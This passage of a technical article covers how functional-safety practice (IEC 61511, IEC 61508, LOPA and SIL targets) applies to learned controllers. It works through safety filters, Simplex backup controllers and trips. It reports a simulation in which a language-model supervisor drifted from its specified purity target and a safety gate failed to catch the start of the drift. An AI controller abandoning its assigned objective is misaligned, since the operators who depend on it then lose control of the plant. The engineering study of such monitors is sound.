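| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A function operates in *low-demand mode* if it has to act no more than once a year, and in *high-demand mode* if it has to act more often. In *continuous mode*, the function keeps the process safe as part of normal operation, so its failure leads to harm unless someone intervenes at once.

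There are two measures because either a test or a demand can reveal that a safety function has failed. If operators test a trip every year and need it every ten years, a test will usually reveal the fault first, so the useful figure is the probability that the trip is broken when a demand arrives. If demands come more often than tests, a demand will usually reveal the fault, when it is already too late, so the useful figure is how often the trip breaks. Kenexis points out that the one-year boundary therefore assumes roughly yearly testing. Marszal would treat a function that operators test before every batch as low-demand even if demands were fairly frequent.

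The robot cell's person detector operates in high-demand mode because people may walk up to the arm many times in a shift. The reactor's trip has traditionally operated in low-demand mode, but a learned controller can move it into high-demand mode.

### Two limits on the basic control system

Under clause 8.2.2 of the current edition, from 2016, a team may not assume that the basic control system, as a cause of demands, fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour. This is about once in eleven years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year. The first edition had the same figure in the same clause, for control systems not built to the standard.

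The other limit applies when the basic control system also serves as a protection layer. On a fired heater, for example, the control system may turn the burner down to a minimum flame when the flow through the tubes drops, which often makes a full shutdown unnecessary. Under clause 9.3.2, as Kenexis quotes it, a team may credit such a layer with reducing risk by at most a factor of ten. In the first edition, this rule was in clause 9.4.2, worded as "below 10", and clause 9.4.3 required anyone who claimed more than ten to design the control system to IEC 61511.

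A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is also the upper edge of the SIL 1 band. A team that assumes a lower failure rate is in effect claiming to have a SIL 1 controller, and must then design, test and maintain it under the full standard. The British safety regulator, HSE, uses the same threshold. Under its guidance, a continuously operating control system is safety-related if a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour is needed to show that the risk is tolerable.

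Together, these limits allow a plant to use a learned controller without anyone certifying the model. IEC 61511 does not require the basic control system to meet its rules, provided that the safety instrumented system is separate enough to work when the control system fails. The analysis already includes a dangerous control failure about once a decade, and engineers choose the other layers to handle it. The calculation is the same whether the cooling valve closes because of a loose wire or a neural network's bad output.

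That argument depends on several assumptions, and the weakest is that the controller fails no more than once in ten years. Clause 8.2.2 restricts optimistic claims, but it provides no evidence that a particular controller achieves this rate. For ordinary loops, Marszal considers 0.1 failures a year very pessimistic, because a plant with 100 loops would then have ten dangerous failures a year, and few plants do. But that judgment comes from long experience with conventional control. Engineers who copy 0.1 from the company's LOPA table for a newly trained controller are assuming its failure rate without evidence.

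Marszal also explains that staff often change control loops without a formal review, and that part of the margin in that pessimistic figure already covers their mistakes. A controller that engineers retrain every few months draws on the same margin.

The trip must also be able to stop any accident the controller could start. The hazard analysis for a PID loop typically considers a valve that sticks open or closed. A learned controller could keep the reactor slightly too cold for an hour, which slows the reaction and lets unreacted feed build up. When the vessel warms again, the built-up feed may be enough to cause a runaway even if the trip stops the feed at 90 °C. A higher SIL does not help if the trip acts on the wrong quantity, so the team has to repeat the hazard analysis for the new controller as well as update the controller's failure rate.

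### The reactor's target with two controllers

Suppose the company tolerates a burst vessel at a frequency of 5×10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 20,000 years. Besides the trip, the reactor has one other layer of protection, a relief valve large enough for the runaway, with a PFD of 0.1. Bridges and colleagues report that when companies checked, they found the isolation valves next to relief valves wrongly closed about 1% to 4% of the time, despite tags marking them as sealed open. The committee behind an industry guidebook therefore set the PFD of such relief valves at 0.1 until a site can prove that its valves do better.

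With a conventional controller that causes one demand every ten years, the trip needs

PFD = 5×10⁻⁵ / (0.1 × 0.1) = 5×10⁻³

which is in the SIL 2 band. If the learned controller causes one demand a year, the result is

PFD = 5×10⁻⁵ / (1 × 0.1) = 5×10⁻⁴

and the trip has to meet SIL 3. Nothing about the chemistry, the vessel or the trip has changed.

Upgrading an existing SIL 2 trip to SIL 3 may require extra sensors and valves, more testing and better protection against human error. Bridges and colleagues argue that ordinary SIL calculations count only the instruments and omit mistakes such as leaving the system in bypass, so a trip calculated as SIL 3 can perform at only SIL 1 in the plant. If they are right, a company that relies on a SIL 3 trip to make up for an unreliable controller may get less protection than it calculated. Reducing the number of demands on the trip is often the better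 investment.

At Beedle's stricter target of 10⁻⁶ a year, the conventional controller already requires a PFD of 10⁻⁴, at the edge of SIL 3, and the learned one requires 10⁻⁵, at the far end of SIL 4. According to Kenexis, clause 9.2.5 of IEC 61511 requires a team to reconsider the process itself, for example by using less hazardous material, if it needs a risk reduction factor of more than 10,000 from all instrumented layers combined. If the reactor relied on an operator alarm with a PFD of 0.1 instead of the relief valve, the alarm and the SIL 3 trip would together have to supply a factor of 20,000 with the learned controller, even at the original tolerable frequency, compared with 2,000 with the conventional one.

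The simple formula breaks down as demands become more frequent. Let λ be the number of dangerous failures of the trip per year, T the time between tests in years, and D the number of demands per year. If failures and demands arrive at random and staff repair the trip whenever a test or a demand reveals a fault, the trip fails to answer a demand about

λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

times a year. With yearly tests and one demand in ten years, the bracket is 0.05, which means that only one trip failure in twenty meets a demand before the next test. It rises to 0.37 at one demand a year and to 0.92 at twelve. It can never exceed 1, because a trip that has failed once needs only one demand to reveal it.

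In high-demand mode, the plant therefore sets a limit on λ itself. The relief valve still stops nine accidents in ten, so the trip may fail dangerously at most 5×10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 5×10⁻⁴ times a year. Dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year gives a PFH of about 5.7×10⁻⁸, again in the SIL 3 band. More frequent demands hardly change this target. A controller that trips the reactor every month is still a bad one, because each shutdown loses production and each restart has its own hazards.

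In a low-demand calculation, engineers may not assume that the control system fails dangerously less than once in about ten years. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) derives that a low-demand protection system requires a control system that fails dangerously no more than once a year, or roughly 10⁻⁴ times per hour. The learned controller's true rate has to fall within this fairly narrow, tenfold range, and other causes use up part of it.

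Those other causes matter because the trip has to respond to all of them. In Beedle's example, a failed level loop contributes 0.1 demands a year and operator error during start-up another 0.2. Chambers (2020) discusses whether to assess each cause of an event separately or all of them together. For a learned controller, the combined approach is safer, because three causes that each just meet the tolerable frequency add up to three times that frequency.

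### Estimating demands without a service history

Nobody appears to have published demand rates for learned controllers. A plant must therefore produce its own figure, and Bridges and colleagues insist that it be defensible. According to Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a page on an engineering forum, experience in a similar application, a reliability analysis or industry data can support the figure. A new model usually lacks both experience in a similar application and industry data.

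Trial operation provides limited evidence that a controller will rarely cause a demand. If demands occur at random and a controller runs for t years without causing one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the demand rate is about 3/t a year. The learned controller at Yokkaichi first ran the column for 35 days. Even if it caused no demand in that time, the upper limit is about 31 a year. A full year without a demand would lower the limit to about 3 a year, and lowering it to the conventionally assumed rate of 0.1 a year would take about thirty years.

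Thirty similar reactors running copies of the same frozen model could provide thirty years of operating evidence in one year, but only if their conditions vary enough. The copies all have the same weaknesses from training, so if all thirty plants used the same feedstock that year, their results would be poor evidence of how the model will handle a different one.

Simulation can fill some of the gap. The engineers list the disturbances that the controller has to handle, estimate how often each occurs, and run the controller through many simulated versions of each to see how often the temperature reaches the trip limit. They then add the products. With invented but plausible numbers for the reactor:

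| Cause | Times a year | Share that reaches the trip | Demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling pump stops | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Feedstock reacts faster than usual | 6 | 5% | 0.3 |
| Control thermometer drifts | 0.2 | 50% | 0.1 |
| Loop hardware fails | 0.1 | 100% | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.6 |

At 0.6 demands a year, the trip needs a PFD of about 8×10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3. Two thousand runs per disturbance would make the shares look precise but wouldn't reduce errors in the simulator, like those Lademann and colleagues encountered on their heating network. If the true share for unusual feedstock were 20% instead of 5%, the total would be 1.5 demands a year and the trip would be in high-demand mode. The list also omits unforeseen disturbances.

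The first months of operation can improve the estimate if staff record more than just trips. Bridges and colleagues criticise sites that leave out failures someone found and corrected before they caused a problem. For a learned controller, this means counting each time an operator takes over the valve because the temperature is climbing, because the trip might otherwise have had to act. Good records are rare. Bridges and colleagues estimate that industry reports about two near misses per accident, when it should report between 20 and 100.

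A sensible starting assumption is that the controller alone will cause one demand a year on the trip, which is then designed for that rate plus demands from all other causes. Three years without a demand from the controller would support this assumption at the 95% level. A plant that assumes 0.1 demands a year may not be able to confirm that figure within the controller's lifetime. It could quickly find out that the figure is too low, however, because the chance of two or more demands in the first year would be less than one in 200 if the true rate were 0.1. IEC 61511 requires the safety system's specification to state the assumed sources and rate of demand, so the plant has a written figure to compare with its trip log.

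### Controllers that save energy near the limit

The reactor controller was rewarded for low water use, so it may have learned to let the temperature average 82 °C instead of the 80 °C the old controller held. This two-degree rise looks harmless because the trip does not act until 90 °C.

A simple model suggests otherwise. If the temperature fluctuates randomly around its average in a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation σ, the number of times a year that it rises through the trip limit is

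N = N₀ · e^(−m²/2σ²)

where m is the margin between the average and the limit, and N₀ is the number of times a year that the temperature rises through its own average. Let that happen once an hour, and let σ be 2 degrees. With a margin of 10 degrees, the temperature reaches the limit about once in thirty years. With a margin of 8 degrees, it does so about three times a year. The controller's software may be working perfectly, and the demand rate has still grown ninetyfold.

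Real temperatures rarely follow a bell curve this far from the average, and large excursions usually have specific causes, such as a failed pump. The numbers are therefore only an illustration, but a smaller margin also leaves less time to respond to such a failure.

Process engineers reasonably answer this objection by pointing out that better control reduces fluctuations, so a plant can run closer to its limit at the same risk. In the model, a controller that cuts σ from 2 to 1.6 degrees lets the plant run at 82 °C with exactly the old demand rate. Whether learned controllers generally reduce fluctuations enough to justify the margin they use is an open question, with apparently no published measurements. Operators can check their own plant by comparing the average temperature, the size of the fluctuations and the highest peaks before and after the change. A vendor's energy figures alone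 aren't enough, because a controller can save water by controlling better or by using up the margin.

### When one fault defeats two layers

The multiplication above assumes that the layers fail independently. According to *Cyber LOPA* (2020), this means that the failure of one layer must not make the failure of another more or less likely. If a controller failure does affect the trip's chance of failing, the calculation must use the probability that the trip fails given that the controller has already failed, which may be far higher than the trip's average PFD.

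The simplest case is a thermometer that the controller and the trip share. If it sticks at 80 °C once every fifty years, only the relief valve can then prevent a burst. The valve fails one time in ten, so the vessel bursts at a frequency of 0.02 × 0.1 = 2×10⁻³ a year. This is forty times the tolerable frequency, whatever SIL the rest of the trip meets.

Two separate thermometers remove most of this risk. But if they are the same type and sit in the same liquid, the same deposit can coat both. If one sticking fault in twenty affects both, the frequency is still 10⁻⁴ a year, twice what the company tolerates. IEC 61511 requires teams to assess such causes of failure shared by the control system and the protection layers, and its rules for very high risk reduction give sensors of the same type as an example.

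The basic control system can also be the shared part. If its failure starts the event, the team may credit only one protection layer that runs through it. For a reactor with a learned controller, the team could credit either an operator alarm on the control system's screens or an automatic feed reduction by the same system, but not both. The chosen layer also needs its own sensor. On the fired heater, the team can't credit the minimum-flame function if the flow sensor that should activate it failed and caused the low flow. A backup controller that takes over after a detected fault doesn't count as independent either, because it shares parts and software with the first and may never receive the signal to take over.

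Protection layers are also not independent if they rely on the same people. Bridges and colleagues allow a team to credit any one work group only once in a scenario. If the analysis credits the shift operators with noticing that the controller is misbehaving and switching it off, it cannot also credit them with answering the high-temperature alarm. Chambers (2016), in a presentation from the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory, says that IEC 61511 gives little or no help with including human factors in LOPA. The usual PFD of 0.1 for an operator's response may be too optimistic after a year in which the controller has needed no intervention.

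Shared training data can cause the controller and the trip to fail together, and no wiring diagram shows this link. Suppose the trip relies on a learned estimate of unreacted material, and the engineers trained both the estimator and the controller on the same plant log, which covers only one supplier's feedstock. Both models may go wrong when a new supplier's feedstock arrives, even if they run on separate computers with separate sensors.

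Suppose the trip fails on 1% of demands under familiar conditions, and 30% of the controller's failures involve unfamiliar feedstock, for which the estimator is wrong, and the trip therefore fails, half the time. The trip then fails on 15.7% of the demands that the controller causes (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157), nearly sixteen times the 1% that the engineers would have used.

IEC 61511's notes on independence list shared items such as processors, input modules, program databases and engineering tools, but not training data. The duty to assess common causes of failure is general enough to cover training data too. For the reactor, the engineers could run the controller and the estimator on the same unfamiliar cases and count how often the estimator fails when the controller does. A shared simulator needs the same scrutiny. If its chemistry is wrong, both models will have learned the same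 error, and a test on that simulator would miss it.

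## Putting a conventional safety layer around a learned controller

Engineers can build the safety layer without training data, so that it contains no training errors. In the usual design, the learned controller issues commands and simple conventional logic overrides them when necessary. The safety argument then depends on that logic, so nobody has to prove that the model is always right. Conventional logic also falls outside the Machinery Regulation's items on self-evolving safety systems.

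*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that a learned controller needs a conventional safety layer because process plants typically require hard safety, where the controller respects its limits at every time step, both during training and in operation. Standard methods of training with constraints mostly offer statistical safety, where the controller respects its limits on average, and only once training has finished.

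### Fixed limits on commands

The simplest layer restricts the command itself. For the reactor's cooling valve, a limiter can restrict both the opening and how far it moves in one step:

u_min ≤ u(k) ≤ u_max

u(k−1) − c ≤ u(k) ≤ u(k−1) + d

Here u(k) is the opening sent to the valve at step k, c is the largest closing movement allowed and d is the largest opening movement allowed. Suppose the valve is at 40% and the learned controller's output suddenly drops to 0%. If the limiter allows 5 points of closing per minute and a minimum of 20%, the valve takes four minutes to reach 20% and then stays there. The limits c and d should differ, because a low d would slow the valve opening that cools the reactor in an emergency.

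A fixed limiter does not adjust to the state of the reactor. A valve opening of 20% may be more than enough at the start of a batch and far too little when the reaction is fastest. A minimum high enough for the fastest stage leaves the learned controller little freedom the rest of the time.

Engineers can make the limit depend on a measurement instead. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, did this on a small rover that a neural network drove along a corridor. Separate software measured the distance to obstacles with a lidar, a laser sensor, and capped the speed at 1.5 metres per second when an obstacle was in an outer zone and 1 metre per second when it was in a closer one. If an obstacle came closer still, the software stopped the rover, and an operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

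Yokogawa's new product runs the learned controller in the same station as the PID loops. A limiter placed in that station could fail together with the controller, and a hazard analysis would treat the limiter as part of the basic control system.

### An independent trip

A trip, unlike a limiter, leaves the commands alone until it shuts the process down. Its setting has to allow for everything that can happen between the moment the measurement reaches it and the moment the shutdown takes effect:

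trip setting = danger temperature − worst heating rate × response time − sensor error

Take a hotter version of the reactor, which runs at 150 °C and whose contents run away at 180 °C. At worst it heats up by 4 °C per minute. The total response time is 3 minutes, which covers the lag of the thermometer in its steel sleeve, the logic, the closing of the feed valve and the reaction of material already in the vessel. The thermometer may read 2 °C too low. The trip must therefore act by

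180 − 4 × 3 − 2 = 166 °C

If the thermometer reads 166 °C, the true temperature may be 168 °C, and a further rise of 12 degrees would bring it to exactly 180 °C. This leaves no margin, so a careful engineer would choose a lower setting.

The worst-case heating rate must hold for every command the model can issue, including those it has never issued. Suppose a year of operating data shows no rate above 1.5 °C per minute. An engineer who used that figure would set the trip at 173.5 °C. If the controller then closed the cooling valve completely for the first time, the true temperature could be 175.5 °C when the trip acted and 187.5 °C before the shutdown took effect.

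A conventional design often covers a closed cooling valve already, because a failed cooling pump has the same effect. The hazard is greater when a learned controller can combine commands. If engineers later let the same model set the feed rate too, full feed with no cooling might heat the vessel by 6 °C per minute, and the trip would have to act by 160 °C. The heating rate also depends on what the controller did earlier, since an hour of running too cold leaves unreacted feed in the vessel. The engineers therefore have to look for the worst sequence of commands as well as the worst single command.

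Command limits can reduce the worst-case rate of change and so allow a higher trip setting. For instance, a mechanical stop could keep the cooling valve at least 20% open, though it would not help if the pump failed. Any limit that the trip calculation relies on has to be as dependable as the trip itself, and a software limiter next to the learned controller would rarely meet that standard.

### Switching to a backup controller

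Because a shutdown stops production, engineers may prefer to keep the process running under a simpler controller. Lui Sha described such an arrangement, the *Simplex architecture*, in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), who wrote a dissertation under Sha, summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to Nesti and colleagues, its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers safely on critical systems and to update control software while it was running.

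A Simplex system contains an unverified high-performance controller, a simple backup controller, and a monitor that switches control between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup does not have to do the same job as the learned controller. For the reactor, a PID controller that wastes water but reliably brings the temperature down would be enough.

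The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate the recoverable region, meaning all the states from which the backup can bring the plant back to normal. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum that a motor balances upright. They approximated the region by an ellipsoid, so that the monitor only had to calculate one number from the angles and speeds x:

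xᵀPx < 1

The matrix P describes the ellipsoid's shape. The monitor switched to the backup when the number reached 1 and returned control to the neural network only after the number fell below 0.1. The wide gap between these thresholds prevents rapid switching, which can itself make a system unstable.

A check on the present state can come too late, because one bad command may take the plant out of the recoverable region. The monitor should therefore predict the next state and test that. Nesti and colleagues left this step out because computing time was short and their ellipsoid was conservative, and they never saw the problem in their experiments. A reactor changes over minutes, so its monitor would have time to compute the prediction. Some newer designs use real-time reachability, which calculates where the plant could go over a longer period.

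The pendulum example also shows how little time a fast loop leaves for computation. Its controller had to deliver a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles, including the neural network's calculation, took 3.98 milliseconds. The monitor checked both the pendulum's position and whether a new command had arrived, so it could also switch away from the network if its command was late.

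### A filter that corrects each command

Switching replaces all of the learned controller's commands, including the harmless ones. A *safety filter* changes a command only as much as it must. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, who work at Bosch, set out the method for plants that follow a linear model:

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k)

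The vector x describes the plant's state, u is the command, and the matrices A and B describe how both affect the next state.

The filter keeps the plant in a *safe set*. Every state in this set is within the plant's limits and has at least one available command that leads to another state in the set. A reactor at 89 °C with a limit of 90 °C is outside the safe set if full cooling can no longer keep it from exceeding the limit.

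A *barrier function* h(x) measures the remaining margin. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter requires that

h(x(k+1)) ≥ (1 − s) · h(x(k)), with 0 < s ≤ 1

This barrier condition limits how fast the plant's margin can shrink. With s = 0.2, the margin can shrink by at most a fifth in each step. With s = 1, the filter intervenes only when the next step would leave the safe set.

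At every step the learned controller proposes a command u_des, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖

subject to h(A·x + B·u) ≥ (1 − s) · h(x), with u inside the actuator's range

If the proposal already satisfies the condition, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter sends the nearest command that does.

With a single valve, this takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the original reactor, which runs at 80 °C, would warm by 2 °C per minute without cooling, and a fully open valve removes 5 °C per minute. With one step per minute and u between 0 and 1,

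T(k+1) = T(k) + 2 − 5u

Take h = 90 − T and s = 0.2. The condition becomes

u ≥ (2 − 0.2 · (90 − T)) / 5

At 82 °C the valve must be at least 8% open, so a proposal of 10% passes. At 88 °C the minimum is 32%, and the filter raises the same proposal to 32%. At 90 °C the minimum is 40%, which is just enough to stop the temperature from rising.

The filter in this example also depends heavily on the accuracy of its model. If a new feedstock warms the vessel by 3 °C per minute and the controller keeps proposing 10%, the filter will still open the valve to only 40% at 90 °C, and the temperature will keep rising. It will settle at 95 °C, where the filter's equation predicts a fall of 1 °C per minute. Engineers can allow for this by designing the filter for the fastest plausible heating, though it will then intervene more often. A linear model needs particular care in a reactor, because heat production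 rises increasingly steeply with temperature.

For larger plants, the hard part is finding the safe set. Exact calculation by dynamic programming does not scale beyond six continuous state variables, according to *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025). The simulated distillation column in Rosenthal's *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) has 82. Wabersich and colleagues avoid the exact calculation by using simpler shapes that lie inside the largest safe set. For a simulated chain of five pendulums with ten state variables, they computed such a shape in about a second, while a classical method had not finished after 24 hours.

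They also ran a filter on a real electric motor that needed a new command every 150 microseconds. They solved the optimisation for all situations in advance and stored the solution as 127 simple formulas, so the filter took at most 28.04 microseconds. The motor's state has only two variables, though. Its control also kept the current inside the safe set throughout, so the experiment did not test whether the filter could bring the motor back from outside.

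| Form | Plant model | Sensors | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command limits | None while running; engineers must know which commands are always harmless | None, if the limits are fixed | Negligible |
| Independent trip | None while running; engineers must know the worst heating rate | One trustworthy measurement, separate from the controller's | Negligible |
| Switching to a backup | Good enough to calculate where the backup can recover | Every quantity that decides whether it can recover | Small for a precomputed region, larger for real-time prediction |
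| Safety filter | Predicts the effect of each command, with a known maximum error | The full state, or a reliable estimate of it | One optimisation in every step, with a guaranteed upper limit |

A safety layer that gives the learned controller more freedom needs more information about the plant. A plant can combine a filter for everyday corrections with a separate trip that works even if the filter's model is wrong.

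### Violation rates and lost performance

Recent experiments suggest that these layers prevent most violations. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), learned controllers without a filter broke their limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of test runs. With the filter, they had no violations under nominal conditions, where the plant behaves as modelled. Such tests cannot replace the mathematical argument, because even 300 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of 1%.

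In the same experiments, the filter accepted a proposal only if it kept the plant safe and improved on a stored backup plan. In its strictest form, it accepted only 35.7% of the learned controller's proposals on a vehicle and 4.4% on a robot arm, so the arm ran almost entirely on its backup plan. A more tolerant test of improvement raised these shares to 98.3% and 97.1%.

Similarly, in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025), an overly cautious estimate of the model's error kept the filter active all the time, and the system respected every limit but did not reach its targets. In *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), filters made even unsafe controllers about as safe as controllers designed to be safe, with varying effects on performance. A controller trained with the safety condition built in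 had no violations and a lower cost than the filtered reinforcement learning controllers. Plant operators who intend to use a filter should therefore account for it when training the controller.

The most detailed test on an industrial process is Rosenthal's simulation of a distillation column. A large language model set new purity targets every five minutes, and conventional control carried them out. Before each change, a gate copied the state of the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits. If the copy broke any limit, the gate blocked the new targets and kept the last accepted ones.

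At one operating point, in six of ten runs without the gate, the language model stopped aiming for the specified purity after a disturbance and set its targets to whatever the column was producing. The gate reduced the accumulated purity error in the worst runs from 11.5 to 0.77. But it did not detect the start of the drift, because each early proposal appeared harmless over the next 30 minutes. By the time the gate intervened, the last accepted target had also drifted, and the gate even blocked the model's attempt to return to the specification. Changing one line of the model's instructions eliminated this behavior in all ten runs.

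The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. In 318 cases it replaced a bad target with the specified one, and in 221 it replaced the specified target with itself. The other 51 blocks ended the run because the gate had not yet accepted a target to fall back on. Fifty of these came from a single operating point where the column behaved well, but the specified purity of 99% was also the upper limit, so an overshoot of less than 0.05 percentage points blocked the first proposal. The reactor's engineers face the same choice of margin when they decide how close the process may run to its trip.

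A safety layer does not make a poor controller perform well. When the feed changed, the ungated language model's error was about ten times that of conventional model predictive control. The language model did better only at bringing the column to its target from unusual starting conditions, where its error was roughly a third as large.

In hardware tests, Nesti and colleagues pushed the balancing pendulum hard, and the backup controller kept it from falling. A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When they simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands, the speed limits kept the rover from colliding. The side zones deserve less confidence. The researchers kept them small because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide, and they argued that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second.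 But their simulated attack removed that limit. The rover completed the course, but one successful run is weaker evidence than a zone sized for the rover's top speed of 3 metres per second, the speed they used to test the front zones.

Some researchers use a learned safety layer. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned filter had no violations in simulations so noisy that a conventional predictive filter could find no solution. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), Durkin, Stolte and colleagues from Shell and Imperial College London used a neural network to correct a learned controller's commands on a simulated polymerisation reactor. They report stable control during start-up and product changes.

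Learned safety layers may improve control, but they lose the main advantage of a conventional layer because somebody must now justify a second trained model. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, state that their method gives a soft guarantee, not a hard one. The method reduced violations in simulation by making the filter more cautious when its recent predictions had been wrong. For the reactor, a learned corrector could sit between the controller and the valve, but the trip should stay conventional.

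None of these experiments took place in an operating process plant. A simulated column usually follows the same equations as the gate that protects it, so the experiments are better evidence for the reasoning behind the layers than for any particular violation rate.

### Official guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* recommends the same general design for operational technology, the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published this voluntary guidance for owners and operators of critical infrastructure on 3 December 2025, together with two other US agencies and partners from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

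CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which a plant reverts to control without AI, and to keep conventional automation or manual operation available as a fallback. They also advise operators to include AI system failures in their functional safety procedures, along with ways to bypass or replace the system. The agencies want contracts to let operators decide when to disable AI features. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Rosenthal's design is consistent with this advice because the language model proposes targets and the rule-based gate determines whether they are safe.

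The agencies also recommend limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. They acknowledge that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds and other sensors as points where a person can step in.

The guidance is useful as a checklist, but it does not cover the engineering questions of how to choose a threshold, how reliable the fallback must be, and whether the conventional controller could still recover the plant when it takes over.

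ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, covers the design more directly. Its scope includes conventional safety functions for AI-controlled equipment, and it has sections on detecting when to switch and on supervising AI with constraints. The IET's guide advises a precautionary approach where there is uncertainty and the consequences can be severe. It also warns that AI makes the whole system more complex, which can reduce its integrity when engineers modify it. A Simplex monitor or safety filter also adds complexity, which is one reason to prefer the simplest adequate layer.

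### Where the layer fails

All four forms assume that the plant has a safe state it can move to. A rover or a robot arm can usually stop. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* relies on this by treating standstill as a known safe state for a simulated car. A reactor that receives its feed gradually also has a fairly safe state, because the reaction dies down once the feed stops. If operators load all the reactants at the start, closing the feed valve achieves nothing. The trip then needs some other action, such as injecting a chemical that stops the reaction, and engineers have to install the equipment for it before they give a learned controller any control over the cooling.

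A backup can also take over too late. At 85 °C, a PID controller with full cooling may easily save a reactor that contains little unreacted feed but be unable to save one that contains a lot. A monitor that only measures temperature can't distinguish the two. If no sensor measures the unreacted feed, the engineers have to assume the largest amount that could have built up under the learned controller, or limit the feed so that the amount stays small.

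Safety filters face the same problem when no available command satisfies the barrier condition. Some designs then use a slack variable, which lets the filter break the condition by a small amount at a high penalty. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) explains that this avoids a deadlock. The optimisation will always return a command, but that command no longer comes with a guarantee. A filter on a real plant should therefore raise an alarm or start a shutdown whenever it uses the slack.

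Nuisance trips weaken a safety layer gradually, because operators who learn that most of its interventions are false will be tempted to bypass it. CISA and its partners warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause unnecessary downtime, and they advise comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. A monitor that checks the reactor once a second makes about 31.5 million checks a year. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the monitor will switch to the backup unnecessarily about 31 times a year. With one real emergency a year, about 97% of its interventions are false.

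Even a short bypass can make a well-designed trip too unreliable. With a conventional controller, the original reactor's trip was allowed to fail on at most one demand in 200. If staff bypass it for 44 hours a year, they use up that whole allowance, even if the trip never fails otherwise. Raising the trip setting from 166 °C to 170 °C is no better. The hotter reactor would have fewer false trips, but it would reach 184 °C in the worst case. The better remedy is to keep the learned controller further from the limit, although this reduces the savings that justified it.

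The robot cell poses a different problem because the safety layer must protect people, and only the camera model can detect them. Conventional logic can limit the arm's speed and movement, but if the model wrongly reports an empty cell, the logic can override it only if a separate sensor detects the person.

A separate sensor can supply some of this evidence. Nesti and colleagues gave their rover's safety software only the lidar and reserved the camera for the neural network, because lidar measures distance directly, without a trained model to interpret it. A robot builder could similarly install a laser scanner that slows the arm when anything comes near. The camera model could slow the arm earlier, for instance when it detects someone walking towards the cell, and the scanner would still slow the arm if the model missed them.

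However, a scanner cannot distinguish a person from a trolley, so the arm would slow down for both. Avoiding these slowdowns is often why builders want a camera model. But if the arm can keep its speed because the model classifies an object as a trolley, people's safety depends on the model again. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception and lets the learned and conventional parts work together more closely than a simple switch allows. The more the conventional part relies on the model's output, though, the more the safety argument has to account for the model's errors. A builder who wants both full speed near trolleys and protection for people has to show that the camera model itself is reliable enough.

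## How IEC 61508 judges software, and where a trained model does not fit

An assessor deciding whether a camera model is reliable enough to protect people will probably start from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electrical and programmable equipment. IEC 61511 and the main machinery standards build on it. According to the consultancy Gofore's guide *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), IEC 61508 is not a harmonised standard under any EU directive, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. Makers of complex safety electronics still use it widely and often have outside bodies assess their products against it. Part 3 covers software, and the current edition of the standard dates from 2010.

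### Why software gets no failure rate

PFD and PFH, the figures that define a SIL, describe random hardware failures. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will wear out, but a large number of relays fail at a fairly steady rate. Software does not wear out. If a programmer types 190 °C instead of 90 °C as the reactor's trip limit, every copy of the trip fails whenever a vessel overheats.

IEC 61508 defines a *systematic failure* as one related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation can eliminate. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an unchanged edition of the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats this definition. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that all software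 faults count as systematic and that the numerical SIL targets do not apply to them.

For software, IEC 61508 instead grades the rigour of the work meant to keep such faults out. This grade, called *systematic capability*, runs from SC 1 to SC 4. A SIL 2 safety function normally needs hardware whose calculated failure probability falls in the SIL 2 band and software developed to SC 2.

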